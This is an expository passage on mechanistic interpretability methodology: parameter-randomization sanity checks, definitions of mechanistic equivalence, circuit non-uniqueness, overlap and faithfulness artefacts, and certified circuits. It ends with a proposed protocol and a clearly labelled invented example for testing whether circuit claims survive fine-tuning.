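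In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) added a requirement that explanations should change when the model does. In their parameter-randomization test, they replaced the learned weights of an image classifier with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the explanation each time. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly did, even with every layer randomized. The Guided Backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

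Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues designed to satisfy their axioms, passed or failed depending on how one compared its maps. The maps still showed the outline of the bird after several blocks of layers had random weights. The ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their scores also stayed similar, but the correlation fell to about zero when the comparison included the signs of the scores.

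The two requirements are compatible because implementation invariance concerns networks that compute the same function, while randomizing the weights changes the function. But neither requirement covers two networks that compute the same function by different mechanisms.

Parameter randomization is also useful beyond image maps. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, these autoencoders scored about as well on reconstruction and automated interpretability as those from trained models. Good scores in an adapted model are therefore weak evidence that its features reflect anything it learned.

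However, random weights aren't always the best control. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of Adebayo's test depends on the images. The study used images containing several objects and trained one model to classify a shape and another to read a digit, so the researchers knew which object each map should highlight. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test. For fine-tuning, the equivalent control is a model trained on a different task chosen by the researchers.

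### Why mechanisms need a different rule

An explanation of mechanism can't simply adopt implementation invariance, because it describes the implementation. Consider two small networks that compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1:

$$\text{Network 1: } (a \lor b) \land \lnot(a \land b) \qquad \text{Network 2: } (a \land \lnot b) \lor (b \land \lnot a)$$

Both networks output 0 when $a = b = 1$. Forcing the gate $a \land b$ in Network 1 to 0 changes that output to 1, while forcing either inner gate of Network 2 to 0 leaves it at 0. The networks give the same output for every input but respond differently to edits, so giving the same explanation for both would mislead anyone who wanted to edit one of them.

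Networks trained on the same task can learn different algorithms. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examined networks that add numbers on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Some add two angles, a method called the Clock algorithm, while others use a different method called the Pizza algorithm. Which one a network learns can change abruptly with its width and the strength of its attention. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Whether a Clock network and a Pizza network have the same mechanism therefore depends on how much detail the explanation includes.

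An explanation's level of detail also determines which changes to the network it should survive. If a network switches from the Clock algorithm to the Pizza algorithm, the claim that it adds angles should no longer hold, but the claim that it uses remainders should. Both claims should survive a function-preserving rescaling of the normalization gains, which changes the weights without changing any step of the computation.

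### Attempts to define the same mechanism

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, define mechanisms by which properties of the input a model relies on. They alter one property at a time, such as the background of a photograph, and call a model invariant to that change if its loss doesn't rise. If $\mathcal{I}(\theta)$ is the set of changes to which a model with weights $\theta$ is invariant, two models are mechanistically similar when

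$$\mathcal{I}(\theta_1) = \mathcal{I}(\theta_2)$$

In one experiment on image classifiers, 60% of the training images contained a small box whose position indicated the label. The researchers then fine-tuned the classifier on 2,500 images without boxes. The fine-tuned classifier was 75.7% accurate on images without a box, but accuracy fell to 23.6% when they put the boxes back in random positions. When they kept the box but swapped the picture behind it, the classifier still gave the label indicated by the box 83.4% of the time. Fine-tuning had taught it to classify clean images without removing its reliance on the box.

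Lubana and colleagues also propose a way to detect a change of mechanism from the weights. They move in a straight line from one model to the other and measure the loss along the way:

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_1 + t\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

One conjecture is that two models that both do well on the data use different mechanisms if the loss rises to a barrier along the straight line between their weights, even after allowing for neurons that swapped places. Fine-tuning with small and medium learning rates usually produced no barrier, while a large learning rate did. The test takes little compute on a LoRA model, where moving along the line from the base model just means multiplying the update by $t$. But the absence of a barrier doesn't show that the mechanisms are the same, since models with different mechanisms can sometimes be connected without one.

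A bigger limitation is that the definition always counts functionally equivalent networks, such as the two XOR networks, as mechanistically similar, because they have the same loss on every altered input. Researchers can use it to check whether a fine-tuned model still relies on a misleading cue, but not whether a circuit survived.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, do look inside the model. They call a high-level algorithm an interpretation, and any model that the algorithm correctly describes an implementation of it. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. In practice the match is approximate, so they require

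$$d_H\left(\Pi_1^{-1}(A_1),\ \Pi_2^{-1}(A_2)\right) < \varepsilon$$

Here $\Pi_i^{-1}(A_i)$ is the set of implementations of interpretation $A_i$, and $d_H$ is the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other.

Useful explanations fall between two extremes of detail. An interpretation that specifies every weight in a circuit has only one implementation, so changing any of those weights breaks it. If an interpretation specifies only the model's outputs, every network with those outputs implements it, which brings back implementation invariance.

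Nobody can list all the implementations of an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with a procedure called Congruity, which doesn't require knowing the algorithm:

1. Find the circuit in each model and make variants of the model by altering components outside it, which should leave the mechanism alone.
2. Take two variants of model 1 and one of model 2. Check whether the two variants of model 1 have representations at least as similar to each other as to those of the variant of model 2. Similarity means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other, in both directions.
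3. Repeat the comparison with the models' roles exchanged, and do all of this $n$ times.

If $s$ counts the comparisons in which two variants of the same model were at least as close, the score is

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

With 10 rounds there are 20 comparisons. If variants of the same model are closer in all 20, the two models are easy to tell apart and the score is $1 - |2 - 1| = 0$. If they are closer in only 10, the representations don't distinguish the models and the score is 1.

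To calibrate the procedure, Sun and Toneva hand-built transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two looked for duplicates by counting. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on working out which of two people receives an object, a task for which earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. Scores averaged 0.13 between families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them, though some pairs of GPT-2 and Pythia models scored unexpectedly high.

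The procedure would be worth trying on a base model and its fine-tunes, which Sun and Toneva did not compare. As with other similarity measures, a high score wouldn't mean that an old probe still works. The procedure also requires finding the right circuit in each model, or the "harmless" alterations may damage the mechanism.

Claims about single components also require a definition of what has to match. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways components may correspond across models: they may do the same job, develop at the same stage of pretraining, occupy the same position, interact with other components in the same way, or correspond to a similar structure in the weights. Trott followed heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models trained from different seeds and found that they developed at very similar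 times but were less consistent in position. A head automatically keeps its layer and number after fine-tuning, so finding it in the same position is little evidence that an interpretability claim still holds unless the head also does the same job.

### One behaviour, many valid circuits

A single behaviour can have many circuits, which makes circuits harder to compare. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every possible circuit. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR, they found 85 circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly. Each could be read as a set of logic gates in 536 ways on average, which gives more than 45,000 candidate explanations. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations in this kind of search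 rose from 38 to 910,000.

These networks are tiny, and a language model may be more constrained because it has to do many things at once. Méloux and colleagues found some support for this: training a network on up to four logic gates together reduced the number of explanations. But the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s still contained 3,209 valid circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) extends the argument to language models. It defines strong non-uniqueness as having two circuits that both preserve the model's performance but share few connections, and it searches for such pairs by penalizing overlap.

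A rediscovery test can therefore return a different circuit when nothing in the model has changed. Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may not matter if an explanation only has to predict or control behaviour. That seems right for an engineer who needs a working intervention, but a researcher who claims that fine-tuning replaced one mechanism with another still needs evidence that the old circuit is gone.

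Circuits may also be less specific to their tasks than they appear. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components were consistent across examples, but removing one task's circuit damaged an unrelated task about as much as removing the unrelated task's own circuit. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but inconsistent between examples. For whole components, a random circuit is therefore too easy a baseline. The circuit for an unrelated task is a better one because it shows how much of the overlap comes from components that the model needs for everything.

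A single task can involve several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) split tasks into variants and searched for a circuit in each. Each variant's circuit remained faithful on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs of variants. Researchers who word their prompts differently before and after fine-tuning may therefore report a new circuit when they have only changed the task.

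### How the measurement can create the result

In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to choose the next step in simple logical proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were fixed at zero. For each model, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in its circuit. The two lists had a Jaccard overlap of 0.666, which looks like strong evidence of a shared circuit.

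However, many heads had tied scores, and the selection rule took tied heads in numerical order, which put the same heads on both lists. When Sheng and Fu chose among tied heads at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, although the circuits and scores had not changed. Overlap between groups of connections was 0.163, against 0.155 for a random baseline. High overlap can be uninformative even without ties. Repeated searches in a single model gave overlaps of 0.78 to 0.80 between groups of connections, but in the 75% sparse model, random selections of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77.

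Cut-offs cause similar trouble for feature dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* reconstructed one seed's map of feature influences from another's with a score of 0.85 out of 1, but only 0.47 when the second map kept just its active features. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to becoming active recovered 73% of the drop in score, while adding back a random 10% recovered 11%. Much of the apparent disagreement between the maps therefore came from features that had barely missed the cut-off. After fine-tuning, researchers should check for near misses before reporting that a feature or head has disappeared.

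A circuit's faithfulness score depends on what replaces the rest of the model. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits, scoring each by how closely it matched the model's output probabilities. In 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs produced by four search methods, the circuit with the better score agreed less often with the model's answers on new prompts. The researchers attribute this partly to the replacement signals, which give the remaining components inputs they would never normally receive. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of the 100 wrong rankings they had selected for the test.

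Some of these disagreements are harmless. A small shift in probability can change an answer when two candidates are nearly tied, so the two measures needn't agree perfectly. In a separate test, Geng and colleagues compared hand-edited circuits with one another, using replacement activations from other prompts. On four language-model tasks, the circuit that a wrong ranking favoured did only 1 to 4 percentage points worse on average, but in one small benchmark model it did nearly 12 points worse. Using zeros as the replacement instead raised the share of wrong rankings on a number-comparison task from 4.4% to 53.4%. Faithfulness scores from a base model and its fine-tune are therefore comparable only if both use the same kind of replacement, and even then a small difference may come from the replacement itself.

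### What a certified circuit guarantees

Some of this instability can be controlled. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run a circuit search on many random subsets of the examples, dropping each example with probability $p_{\text{del}}$. They keep a component only if the search selects it in more than a share $\tau$ of the subsets. The component then tolerates up to $r$ changes to the set of examples, where each change adds, removes or replaces one:

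$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

If someone changes $r$ examples, a random subset leaves out all of them with probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, in which case the search has the same input as before. The changes can therefore reduce the component's share of the votes by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. The component keeps a majority as long as $\tau - (1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}) \ge 0.5$, and solving for $r$ gives the formula.

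With the default settings for image models, $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the ratio is 1.17 and the guarantee covers one change. Covering five changes at the same threshold requires $p_{\text{del}}$ to be at least 0.887, so each search would run on about a ninth of the examples.

The theorem as stated promises slightly more than this, namely that the component would be certified again with the changed examples. The formula doesn't support that. Suppose the search always selects a head, until someone adds an example that makes it reject the head whenever that example is present. The head's share falls from 100% to 60%, which is still a majority but well below the 95% needed for certification. What the formula does guarantee is that the majority vote won't change. (Because Anani and colleagues estimate the votes from 1,000 random subsets, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.)

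The certificate for a base model doesn't apply to the fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can change every vote. It also doesn't show that the circuit is correct, since a search that returned the same ten heads for every model and task would be perfectly stable. Still, certification could make rediscovery tests more reliable. If a head is certified as inside the circuit in the base model and outside it in the adapted one, a few unusual examples are unlikely to explain the difference. The extra computation is modest, at about 2.4 times that of a single search.

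### A test protocol

The protocol below is a synthesis of the results above and of the gaps in the fine-tuning studies. It isn't an established standard.

1. **State the claim's scope.** Name the checkpoint, the task and the range of prompts, and say what should stay the same: the components, their roles, the direction of a probe or its accuracy at a fixed threshold. Write this down before looking at the adapted model.
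2. **Vary one thing at a time.** Start from one reference fine-tune. Change which parameters are trainable while keeping the objective, the data and the distance moved the same. Then change each of the others in turn. Measure distance in the same way throughout, for example by how far the output probabilities move on ordinary text.
3. **Run both the reuse test and the rediscovery test.** Use the same prompts, cut-offs, rule for ties and replacement activations in every model.
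4. **Report the chance floor and the rerun variation.** For circuits, the floor should include the circuit of an unrelated task. For feature directions, it should be the best match among as many random directions as the dictionary has entries. Rerun variation needs a repeated search in the unchanged model and a repeated fine-tune with another seed.
5. **Include a change that should break the claim.** Random weights work for dictionaries. They work less well for circuits, because a random model can't do the task and leaves no performance to reproduce. Training the model to do the opposite is a better choice there.

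The results of step 4 also put overlaps on a common scale. If $O$ is the observed overlap, $F$ the floor and $C$ the overlap between repeated searches in the unchanged model, then

$$\text{adjusted survival} = \frac{O - F}{C - F}$$

A value of 0 means no more overlap than the floor, and 1 means as much overlap as the search could be expected to find if nothing had changed. The score is meaningful only if $C$ is clearly larger than $F$, which it wasn't in Sheng and Fu's sparse model. Researchers also still need to say which overlap they measured, because different measures can give three different verdicts on the same pair of circuits.

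### An invented example

Suppose researchers study a model with 1,024 attention heads. The model completes "The meeting was on Tuesday but has moved to Friday. The meeting is on" with "Friday". They find a circuit of 50 heads and claim that these heads select the latest value both before and after fine-tuning on customer-service conversations.

For a more direct test of the heads' role, the researchers copy the 50 heads' outputs from a second prompt with different days. They count how often the model then answers with the latest day from the second prompt. All fine-tunes are matched for distance except where the table says otherwise. **Every number here is made up.**

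| What the researchers test | Faithfulness of the 50 heads | Old heads found again | Role test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, new prompts | 0.90 | 43 | 84% |
| LoRA, two seeds | 0.88, 0.87 | 39, 41 | 82%, 80% |
| Full fine-tuning, two seeds | 0.86, 0.87 | 33, 35 | 81%, 79% |
| LoRA, different data | 0.88 | 40 | 82% |
| LoRA, preference training | 0.85 | 38 | 78% |
| LoRA, four times the distance | 0.71 | 28 | 55% |
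| LoRA, trained to give the old value | 0.84 | 37 | 6% |
| Base model, circuit of an unrelated task | 0.35 | 20 | 9% |

(The last row tests the unrelated task's own circuit, which shares 20 heads with the original one.)

On average, the search finds 40 of the old heads after LoRA and 34 after full fine-tuning. With a floor of 20 and a ceiling of 43, adjusted survival is $20/23 = 0.87$ for LoRA and $14/23 = 0.61$ for full fine-tuning. The gap of 6 heads is larger than the difference of 2 between seeds, so the method of fine-tuning may well matter, although two seeds each are too few to be sure. Faithfulness is almost the same for both, so someone who only wants to reuse the circuit needn't care which method the developer used. Distance has a larger effect than method, since adjusted survival under LoRA drops to $8/23 = 0.35$ at four times the distance.

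The model trained to give the old value shows a flaw in the original claim. It outputs "Tuesday", the opposite of what the claim predicts, yet the old circuit has a faithfulness of 0.84 and 37 of its heads reappear. Researchers who ran only those two tests would have concluded that the claim survived, because the tests show that the same heads are still involved but not what they do. The role test detects the reversal, with its result falling to 6%.

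The researchers should therefore split the claim in two. The first claim is that this model selects between an old value and a new one in these heads. This held in every fine-tune at the reference distance. The second is that the heads select the new value. This held except after training to select the old one, and became much less reliable at four times the reference distance.

### Claims about a single checkpoint

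One can object that many findings don't need to survive fine-tuning. A team investigating why a deployed model leaked a customer's address needs to understand that model, and may never use the explanation again. The explanation is still correct if the next version works differently, so requiring it to survive fine-tuning would mean rejecting a true account of one model because of facts about another.

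The objection is sound, but a claim that relies on it has to name the checkpoint. "In the March release, these 12 heads copied the address from the customer's file" needs no evidence about later releases. If the developer keeps updating the model under the same name, "The model copies addresses with these 12 heads" does need that evidence, because readers will apply the claim to whichever version they are using. A claim about how language models in general copy addresses also needs evidence from several unrelated models.

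If the team names the checkpoint, it can skip only the tests that involve fine-tuned versions meant to preserve the finding. It still has to repeat the search on new prompts, compare the 12 heads with the circuit of an unrelated task, and include a control that should make the explanation fail. If another search in the March release finds 12 different heads that work just as well, the team can say that its 12 heads are sufficient to copy the address, but not that they are the ones the model used.
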